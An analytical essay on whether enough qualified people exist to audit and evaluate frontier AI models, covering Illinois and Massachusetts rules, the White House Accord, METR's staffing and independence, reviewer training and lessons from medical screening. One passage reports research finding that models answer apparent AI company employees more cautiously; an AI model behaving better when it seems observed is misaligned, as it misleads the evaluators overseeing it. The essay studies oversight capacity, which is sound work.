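The Illinois law is the only one of these that is already binding. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits check only whether companies keep their own promises, an approach Irwin (2026) calls fairly light-touch in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having auditors assess whether the largest developers' practices are good enough.

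The Massachusetts proposal would need the most reviewers. Besides a yearly compliance audit, it would have outsiders evaluate models for catastrophic risk about three times a year. The state Senate passed the proposal on July 24 as part of an economic development bill, but the version the House had passed two weeks earlier contains nothing on frontier AI. The two chambers were still negotiating on December 3, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The bill will die if they don't agree by January 5, when the session ends.

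The White House Accord has the nearest deadline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is also supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by the same date. The companies will therefore be recruiting auditors and safety staff at the same time, largely from the same small group of people.

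Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months or years instead of visiting for a single test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier company take them in, comparing them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Irwin, news came in October that six METR staff would receive employee-like access. If each of the six companies in the Accord took six embedded evaluators, they would need 36 people in total.

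### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a law like the Massachusetts proposal covered five companies with one model each, and required three risk evaluations and one audit per company each year. That makes 20 evaluations. If each needs 200 hours of expert review, the total is 4,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, but a reviewer also has to design tests, write reports and keep up with new models. If that leaves 1,000 hours for review, four reviewers would be enough. The numbers of companies and hours are invented.

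Four people can meet this standard of review now, but it would take 32 after three years if the number of evaluations doubled every year. The table shows what happens if the reviewer pool, the people qualified and available to give expert labels, grows by only 50% each year.

| | Evaluations | Reviewers needed | Reviewers available | Hours available per evaluation | Standard error of a plain audit |
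|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 4 | 4 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| After one year | 40 | 8 | 6 | 150 | 2.3 points |
| After two years | 80 | 16 | 9 | 113 | 2.7 points |
| After three years | 160 | 32 | 13.5 | 84 | 3.1 points |

(The last column assumes half an hour per label and a model that gets 80% of its answers right.)

No single year's increase looks like a crisis, but by the third year the margin of error is 50% wider. Better statistical methods would only delay this. Prediction-powered inference nearly halves the number of labels needed by the developer that uses doctors as reviewers, but if demand doubles every year, growth cancels that saving in about ten months.

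The average also doesn't show busy periods. If all five companies' risk evaluations fell due in the same month, they would take 1,000 hours. A reviewer who manages 1,000 hours a year does about 83 in a month, so the evaluators would need 12 people instead of four. A legislature could solve this at almost no cost by setting deadlines that are spread over the year.

AI could take over more of the work, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, but it can't yet do everything. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading transcripts is probably easier to automate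 than either task, so the shortage may become worst among people who can decide what to test.

### Who does this work now

METR, probably the best-known independent evaluator, had 35 people in August 2026. It was offering up to $503,000 a year and still couldn't hire enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that the supply of talent limited its growth. METR researcher Neev Parikh said he would be very happy if the whole field grew tenfold.

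METR's job advertisements also suggest a tight market. In 2024, METR offered research scientists between $158,000 and $365,000. By March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000, and exceptional candidates could get much more. The posts aren't identical, so the figures don't measure a pay rise exactly. Spread over 1,000 review hours, the August maximum is about $500 an hour, the same as the oncologists' rate.

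Even at that salary, the 32 reviewers in the example would cost only about $16 million a year. Companies can offer more than salary, though. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was close to the companies' but came without equity. He expected that clear regulation would persuade more company employees to join, and that the field could then expand very quickly. This hiring would help most if the recruits had been making models more capable, because hiring from the companies' safety teams would take people away from internal review.

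Governments employ evaluators too. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But the number of institutes is a poor guide to the number of reviewers, and adding up the reviewers available to each organization would count some people more than once. METR partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which leaves its staff less time to work inside companies.

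Ordinary grading is a separate and larger market. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit doctors, lawyers and other professionals by the hour to write and grade material for AI developers. The developer in the doctors example could probably fill its 200 hours this way. It would be much harder to hire someone by the hour who can read an agent's transcripts, notice that the experiment in them makes no sense, and question the engineers who ran it.

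Consultancies are another source of reviewers. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a wide range of companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told her that many existing evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Firms like his could supply reviewers who have never worked at an AI company, although some of these firms may also sell services to AI companies.

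### Why headcount overstates the supply

METR's 35 people could not come close to covering the third year's 160 evaluations alone, even though those evaluations need only 32 reviewers. Some of the 35 do research or run the organisation, and METR spends much of its time inventing the methods that reviewers use. Not all of the remaining staff can review every kind of risk.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't check a role that none of them understands (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By this standard, if a developer has people in eight specialties, 4,000 hours of review requires eight people for about 500 hours each instead of four full-time reviewers. The biologist and the expert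 on computer clusters can't fill in for each other when one of them is busy.

Some reviewers also need a security clearance, because testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon can involve classified information. Governments take months to vet people and seldom clear foreigners, so an excellent virologist in another country may be unable to help with such a test.

Together, the requirements exclude most potential reviewers. Suppose 200 people could in principle evaluate a frontier model, and a quarter of them know enough biology for a particular test. If half of those have the right clearance, half of the remainder have no recent ties to the developer, and half of the people still left are free when the test begins, about six remain. These fractions are invented, and in reality the requirements aren't independent. People who understand a company's training systems have often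 learned about them by working there, so a rule against ties disproportionately excludes the best-informed candidates.

Joe Benton, for example, explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that he left Anthropic in August and would soon join METR because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. His experience would be most useful in a review of Anthropic, where he also has the most obvious conflict of interest. METR could assign such recruits to other companies for a year or two, but former employees of AI companies often hold shares in their former employer and could gain from a harsh review of a rival.

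Even a suitable reviewer can do little without access. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor gets nothing done with either a million documents or none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. Incomplete access also uses up expert time, because reviewers may have to redo part of their analysis when they receive the rest of the evidence. A critical post on a security blog, flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, gives an example. During their first two visits, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked with 285 transcripts, less than a quarter of the total, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They received the full set only on their third visit.

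The company under review can also control how fast outsiders work. Hall and Thompson report that the investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text they could process with its models, which eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI agreed, but a less cooperative company could slow an investigation down without refusing anything outright.

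### The dispute over independence

METR depends on AI companies for access, and many of its staff know people who work at them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The concern about independence rests partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

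Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics have pointed to individual evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and promoted work on AI risk.

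A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from frontier companies or their employees, but it accepts free access and computing power from companies. Its policy is to remove conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well placed to judge what the models can do.

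The community is small, as the reply says, but that explains the conflicts of interest without removing them. METR has openly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold, which is better evidence in METR's favour. Social ties evidently don't stop it from publishing unwelcome findings, though one such case can't rule out that reviewers go easier on friends in smaller matters.

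Gyges has a strong case on staffing. METR has 35 people, too few to keep a team of six at each company in the Accord. The charge about authority is also hard to answer, because METR cannot turn a voluntary arrangement into a legal right. A law could create that right and protect evaluators whose findings displease a company.

Embedded evaluators may find it harder to stay independent. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday drinks will become friendly with the staff and eventually find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". flyingpenguin also objects that OpenAI defined the period under investigation, assembled the data, supplied the credits and had the right to redact the report.

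An evaluator could rotate its embedded staff to limit the first problem, but each new reviewer would need time to learn the company's systems. If that takes two months, a yearly rotation uses a sixth of reviewers' working time.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

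More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out terms for such arrangements in an open letter on September 18. The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. They support embedding at every frontier company, on five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
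- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them show where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Companies may redact only to protect a few listed interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
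- Their access equals that of the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from the data of customers and other third parties.

These terms answer several of the critics' objections, but some would make the shortage worse. The ban on other significant business would exclude most firms that grade outputs for the same developers, and perhaps some large consultancies. Having two organisations evaluate each model would double the 4,000 hours in the example, unless they divided the work. The extra hours may be worthwhile, since two teams are less likely than one to overlook a problem. Many of the signatories also work for evaluation organisations that could win contracts under such a scheme. That is a reason to ask who else supports the conditions, though not to reject them.

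### Sharing and rationing reviewers

Evaluators can get more out of the existing pool by sharing rare specialists. Suppose ten organisations each need a toxicologist for 100 hours a year. If each hired one, they would take ten toxicologists out of the market and have no toxicology work for them for most of the year. One toxicologist on a shared roster could do all 1,000 hours of work, provided the ten organisations don't all need that person in the same week. The roster would have to record each specialist's employers, shareholdings and clearances, so that an evaluator could rule out conflicts before a test begins.

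A roster only lists people who might be available. To be sure of help within days of an incident, an evaluator has to pay experts a retainer to keep time free. If it reserves 100 hours at $500 an hour and uses 60, each hour of work costs about $833. This would be wasteful for a routine audit planned months ahead, but cheap during an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. The company under review shouldn't be able to cancel the retainer, or it could punish an evaluator for an unflattering report. A fund that all the companies pay into would avoid this.

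Standard formats for evidence also save time. When every developer describes its tests differently, reviewers spend their first days finding out what the files contain. If a common format cut this preparation from 40 hours to 10 per evaluation, the 20 evaluations in the example would need 600 fewer hours.

Evaluators have begun to write such standards. According to its careers page, METR has contributed to two, STREAM and AEF-1. AEF-1 defines terms for credible evaluations, and the open letter's signatories say several organisations have begun to adopt it. A standard can't make companies report honestly, and they may learn to meet its requirements without revealing much, so reviewers still need the right to ask for more evidence.

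Governments could do some of the evaluations until there are more private reviewers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were working on a bill with such a transition. Government evaluators have no commercial ties to the companies, and a government can clear its own staff for classified work. But Irwin reports that most people working on the idea in the United States prefer outside organisations, because they expect bureaucracy and politics to slow a public agency. States also have small budgets. Hiring people away from METR would not increase the number of reviewers, so a government would need to recruit from other fields, such as aviation safety or laboratory inspection.

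Some states are starting with smaller steps. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which advocates independent verification, reports that Virginia ordered a formal study in April and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. A pilot lets a few evaluators gain experience before a mandate creates more demand than they can meet. The Illinois law's 2028 start date serves the same purpose if the companies and their auditors use the time to gain experience.

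AI companies already employ a larger pool of qualified reviewers. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review one another's models. Their staff have the skills and would not go easy on a competitor out of friendship. But they would learn the competitor's secrets and could profit by delaying its releases. Curi reports that some people think the companies compete too fiercely to review one another's models. The companies might still share narrower tasks, such as checking whether a grader's rubric contains errors.

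If none of this provides enough reviewers, somebody has to limit the work sent to them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for 2027. Its programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Writing a paper now takes much less work, but an expert still has to check it. Each author may therefore submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each includes a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

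Despite the limit on submissions per author, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier editions. If each paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews needed has grown from about 2,400 to almost 5,000. A limit per author can't control the total when more people submit. The total might have been even higher without the limit, but there is no way to tell.

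The videos may help more. A reviewer can find out in a few minutes whether an author understands the central step, and an author who doesn't understand it may decide not to submit. An AI developer could similarly have the engineers who ran a test explain it to the evaluators and answer questions. This would also give auditors access to people, which Chiodo considers essential.

If auditors can read only a few of a company's transcripts, they should draw them at random or choose them themselves. They are looking for the company's worst failures, which the company would have every reason to leave out if it made the selection. Hiring committees can safely let candidates choose their best work, because they want to see what candidates can do. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) discusses a proposal by theory faculty that these committees should consider at most three of a candidate's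 works from July 2026 onward, which would save reading time.

Unreviewed work is also a bigger problem for regulators than for conferences, because a paper that STOC doesn't read does little harm, whereas a developer can release a model that no outsider has tested. A cap on evaluations therefore protects the public only if developers must hold back models until they have been evaluated. 金融界 raises the possibility that companies will have to slow their releases if there are too few researchers to evaluate new models in time. But under voluntary commitments such as the Accord, a company can release an unevaluated model anyway.

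## Keeping reviewers' skills and training new ones

Rationing the work makes a small reviewer pool go further, but the pool also has to replace the people who leave it. A simple formula describes how it changes:

reviewers next year = reviewers now × (1 − share who leave) + trainees who qualify

As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 people can review frontier models and 15% of them leave each year, perhaps for better-paid work at an AI company. After one year 34 remain, so six trainees have to qualify that year to keep the pool at 40, or 26 to increase it by half, to 60.

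### The effect of a three-year delay

If training takes three years, everyone who will qualify in the next two years has already started. Suppose six people started in each earlier year, and the field now admits 26 a year while the need for reviewers grows by 50% a year.

| | Reviewers needed | Available if training takes one year | Available if training takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
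| After one year | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After two years | 90 | 77 | 40 |
| After three years | 135 | 91 | 60 |

To have 135 reviewers in the third year, the field would need 101 people to start training now, and it has only 40 reviewers to teach them. It would need more trainees if some dropped out.

Teaching also takes time away from reviewing. If each trainee needs 100 hours a year from an experienced reviewer, and each reviewer has 1,000 hours a year, the 78 trainees in the third year will take up almost a fifth of the pool's time. That reviewing time is lost before the larger intake does any reviewing.

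The delay also makes cuts to training hard to notice at first. If the field stopped admitting trainees today, it would still have 40 reviewers in two years, but the number would drop to 34 in the third year. If it resumed training only then, it would have about 25 reviewers left just before the first new trainees qualified.

Persuading reviewers to stay enlarges the pool sooner than training new ones. If 10% left each year instead of 15%, and six trainees still qualified each year, the pool would have two more reviewers after one year than it otherwise would, and about five more after three.

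### Beginners' work goes first

Many beginners learn to judge by doing routine grading, coding and checking, which is the first work that evaluators hand to an automated judge. Alnasser and colleagues' automated judge classified 32,340 replies, and an expert labelled 320 of them. Without the automated judge, a project of that size would have needed a team of research assistants, some of whom would have become good at classifying replies.

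The items left for human review are poor material for training beginners. Many are doubtful or disputed, so a beginner may get different answers from different experts. Beginners who see only these items also don't learn what an ordinary good answer looks like.

Better models also slow down trainees' learning. To see 100 incorrect answers, a trainee would have to read about 500 random answers from the original doctors' model, which takes 250 hours. With the improved model, it would take 2,000 answers and 1,000 hours.

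AI already appears to be reducing entry-level work in some occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study jobs that AI can partly do, such as software development. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

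Students may be reacting to AI's effect on jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data cited in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

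None of these figures is a count of evaluators. American universities still produce far more computing graduates each year than the 26 people in the example, and evaluators also come from medicine, biology and law. Most students who enrolled in 2026 won't graduate until about 2030. The fall in graduate students is more worrying, because evaluators often need research experience. But it may have other causes, such as fewer students from abroad. A count of junior posts at evaluation organisations would be more useful, but nobody seems to publish one.

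### Do experts lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using it for only some patients.

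*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results for 19 experienced doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on the software.

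Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, says it isn't clear how the researchers selected patients, or whether those examined without AI after the change were chosen at random. Zhou also notes that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes could explain the fall.

However, the later group of patients contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the doctors should have found slightly more in that group. This makes the result more convincing. On the other hand, they found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods.

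Two later studies found no such loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues covered more than 4,700 matched examinations at a single centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, reports that detection without AI didn't deteriorate and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study team included developers of the software, and none of the doctors were beginners. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was largest among less experienced endoscopists, which is hard to reconcile with Zhou's account of a group with 28 years' experience on average.

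Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
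| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, because the three who started with the lowest rates did only 56 of that group's 476 examinations after AI. The software therefore seems to have helped them without improving their own skill much.

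The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). A true ratio of about 0.8 would fit both studies and mean a drop from 28.3% to about 24% in Norway. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors lost access to the software altogether, while the Polish ones kept switching between working with and without it.

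Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on people who review AI outputs. Suppose the doctors' developer has experts who catch 80% of errors. If their catch rate fell by the same proportion as in the Polish study, they would catch about 63%. If they then labeled 400 random outputs and found no lethal advice, the developer could rule out only rates of such advice above about 1.2%, instead of 0.9%. That is a moderate loss, but the developer wouldn't know about it unless it tested its experts.

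### How British breast screening keeps readers in practice

Breast screening in Britain uses a minimum caseload and a proficiency test to maintain reviewers' skills. Two specialists, called readers, examine every mammogram, and each reader must examine at least 5,000 a year (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*). All readers also take a proficiency test called PERFORMS. The test has 60 cases, many of them difficult, and readers can take a new set twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*).

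Under England's current rules, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (updated in September 2024), services compare each reader's test results with their results in daily work every year. At the annual appraisal, readers discuss how many women they called back for more tests and how many cancers they found. National centres train new readers, run refresher courses and give individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

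The minimum of 5,000 mammograms was originally based on expert opinion. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) later tested it using the records of 759 English readers and 6.1 million women.

| Mammograms read per year | Women called back | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Share of women called back who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.3% | 7.6 | 14.4% |
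| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with more practice gave fewer false alarms but found no more cancers. Practice may not be the cause, because services may give more work to their best readers. The records also couldn't link readers to cancers that both readers missed. The figures show no natural threshold at 5,000, and the United States sets its threshold at 480 and Australia at 2,000. In the English data, 42% of readers fell short of 5,000.

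Practice on that scale is possible because mammograms are quick to read. IT Brief UK reports that NHS specialists have about four hours a week for their 5,000 scans. At half an hour per answer, an AI reviewer would need 2,500 hours for 5,000 answers, which is more than a working year. An evaluator could set aside the same four hours a week, which would cover about 360 answers over 45 working weeks, but no evidence shows whether that is enough practice.

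The test seems to measure real ability. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers' test scores with their results in practice over three years. Readers who found many cancers in practice scored better than those who found few and gave many false alarms. Chen (2016), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, reports that 59 new readers found 72% of the cancers in a difficult set, while 726 more experienced readers found 86%.

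Tests may also improve performance. In 2021, the organisers offered a set to help readers recognise harmless features. Chen and colleagues tested 317 readers before and after it, and the share of women the readers would have called back fell significantly. Readers chose whether to take part, so some of the fall may have other causes.

A short-staffed service can let this kind of work lapse. NHS England's *Screening Quality Assurance visit report* describes a June 2025 inspection of the Kettering breast screening service, which had no radiologist in post at the time. The service still met most of its performance standards, but it had stopped doing a significant number of mandatory audits and reviews. An evaluator with too few reviewers would probably be tempted to do the same, because the effects take years to appear.

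### When AI reads half the images

On November 23, 2026, England launched EDITH, a breast cancer screening trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It tests whether AI can replace one of the two readers used in screening, at 30 planned sites (The New Statesman, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

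If AI replaced one of the two readers of each mammogram, the remaining work might not keep everyone in practice. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers at two English centres each examined an average of 6,000 women's mammograms a year. Halving the work would leave each reader with 3,000, well below the minimum. The centres could keep all 22 readers and let them fall short, or give the work to 13 readers, who would each still examine about 5,000. With 13, the centres would have fewer people to cover absences and to teach.

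Less practice may do only modest harm. If the pattern in the English data holds, a reader who goes from reading 5,000 mammograms a year to 2,500 would call back about 5.7% of women instead of 5.3%.

Data from Norway give an idea of how much radiologist time that would take. The country's 95 screening radiologists each do about 5,200 readings a year, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026). Replacing one reader with AI would save them a little over three person-years of reading. If false alarms then rose as the English data suggest, the extra follow-up examinations would reduce that saving by about half a person-year.

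The AI saves little time overall, because these radiologists spend only 9% of their time reading. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the share of women called back rose from 3.2% to 5.5% for any reason, the extra examinations would take more time than the AI saved.

The review *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* cites warnings that radiologists could become less familiar with normal images if AI took over reading them. A yearly minimum that counted only the number of images wouldn't prevent this. An evaluator that escalates only doubtful answers would create the same problem for its experts. The random audit partly remedies this by keeping ordinary answers in their workload.

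Services can also share images to protect their readers' practice. Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, a service may help another with its reading only if all its own readers still reach the minimum. Evaluation organisations could apply a similar rule before lending out work that their own staff need for practice.

### Training and practice within 200 hours

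The doctors' developer could set aside part of its 200 expert hours for three purposes. One is training on live answers. A trainee labels 40 of the randomly chosen answers and writes down reasons, and an expert labels the same answers separately. The two then spend 15 minutes comparing their labels for each answer. The trainee's labels don't count in the results. Random answers suit beginners because they show the normal mix of good and bad. Experts should keep handling the answers about children's doses.

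Trainees can also practise on an archive of adjudicated answers. This shadow review takes little new expert time, and the developer can choose the proportion of incorrect answers. An archive of 100 answers could include 50 incorrect ones, while a random sample of 100 from the improved model would include about five. Trainees still need some practice at the normal proportion, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

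The archive can also serve as an entrance test. Suppose a trainee has to catch at least 40 of the 50 errors to pass. A trainee who matched the experienced mammogram readers, who found 86% of cancers, would pass about 92% of the time, while one who matched the new readers' rate of 72% would pass about 13% of the time. The developer should also check how many correct answers the trainee rejects, because a trainee could otherwise pass by rejecting everything.

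Biopsies confirm the cancers in PERFORMS, but the verdicts in an archive of medical answers come only from other experts, so the archive would train newcomers to repeat any mistake those experts share. The developer should leave out cases on which qualified people still disagreed, or use them only to teach that opinions differ. The developer also has to keep adding cases, because guidelines change and new models make new kinds of mistakes.

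The remaining purpose is to give reviewers regular work without AI, which experts called for after the Polish study, according to The Decoder. This adds no work if reviewers already record their own verdicts before they see an AI's critique. The developer can plant 20 known errors among the answers to check whether reviewers are keeping their unaided skill.

| Use of expert time | Hours | Judgments given up |
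|---|---|---|
| Feedback to trainees on 40 live answers | 10 | 20 |
| Second review and adjudication of 20 answers for the archive | 12.5 | 25 |
| Twenty planted errors | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 32.5 | 65 |

(The archive row assumes that a quarter of the answers need a third opinion.)

The total is 16% of the budget, or $16,250 at the oncologists' rate, plus the trainees' pay. The best division of the 400 judgments was 200 for dose answers, 160 for random answers and 40 for doubtful ones. The developer would now give up the reviews of all 40 doubtful answers and 25 of the random ones. By the earlier estimates, those 65 reviews were worth about $27,000, and losing them would raise the standard error of the share correct from 2.3 to 2.5 points.

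Twenty planted errors are too few to detect a gradual loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 63% in the share of planted errors caught, the developer would need about 107 planted errors in each of two periods. That would take a single reviewer more than 50 hours per period, so it makes more sense to pool a whole team's results over several evaluations.

Ten hours of feedback per evaluation is about enough to keep a small pool at its present size. In the earlier example of four reviewers and 20 evaluations a year, that would provide 200 hours of feedback a year, enough for two trainees at 100 hours each. If 15% of the reviewers leave each year, the pool needs one new reviewer roughly every 20 months. Training takes three years, so the pool needs about two trainees at any time. It would need about eight to add reviewers at the rate in the 40-person example, and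 their feedback would take 39 hours per evaluation, a fifth of the budget.

Training a reviewer yields far more review time than it takes if the trainee stays in the field. The training takes 300 hours of an expert's time over three years. A reviewer who then works 1,000 hours a year, with a 15% chance of leaving each year, provides about 6,700 hours on average. But much of that work may be for other organisations, so a developer that pays for the training by itself may get little of the benefit. A shared training fund would spread the cost.

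### Fellowships and courses

Formal programmes can provide some of the newcomers. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowships in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). People from its programmes went on to work at places such as Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI trains people for research and policy work, and it doesn't say how many became evaluators. If one in ten did, that would be about seven a year, just over the six needed to keep a pool of 40 at the same size. They would still need practice in reviewing.

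Universities also teach some of the skills auditors need. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of them, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Irwin adds that training enough auditors may take longer than many people realise. There seems to be no public count of people trained specifically to evaluate frontier models, and no common test like PERFORMS that employers could use to tell who is ready.

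### Why the shortage may ease

The three-year delay is based on the assumption that most newcomers have little experience. Auditors and security specialists already know how to gather evidence and question engineers, so they might qualify in less than a year. If 26 of them joined within a year, the pool of 40 would reach 60 two years sooner than in the table.

Breast screening offers a good precedent for training new reviewers. In the early 2000s, the NHS began letting specially trained radiographers, who take the images, read mammograms as well. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* covers 759 readers, including 235 of these radiographers, and reports no difference between them and consultant radiologists in cancers found or women called back. But the radiographers already knew mammograms well and completed an accredited course. A financial auditor who has never worked with language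 models would have more to learn.

AI tutors could shorten training as well. They can explain mistakes at any hour and invent as many practice cases as a trainee wants. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI did better afterwards on measures of quality, but they studied only six doctors. The Norwegian trial suggests that help during the work isn't enough by itself. A tutor that makes trainees commit to a verdict before it explains the answer might teach them more, although they could also learn the tutor's errors.

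Better judges would reduce the number of expert labels needed. If ρ² for the doctors' judge rose from 0.46 to 0.80, each expert label would be worth five labels in a plain audit, up from 1.8. With demand doubling every year, this would offset about 17 months of growth. The gain could be smaller, because the models under test improve too.

AI may also come to judge better than the experts. In Taib and colleagues' study, commercial software distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better than the average of 1,258 readers on 600 PERFORMS cases, with an AUROC of 0.942 against 0.878. The study could compare them because biopsies and later check-ups showed which breasts had cancer. Where only experts can say whether an answer is right, an evaluator needs skilled experts to establish that an AI judge has become better than they are.

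The field has to decide how many people to train before it knows how good judges will become. Training 26 people this year instead of six would take an extra 6,000 hours of reviewers' time over three years. If the field still needs the additional 20 reviewers when they qualify, they will provide 20,000 hours in their first year. On these figures, the larger intake is worthwhile if the chance that the field will need them for at least a year is more than 30%.
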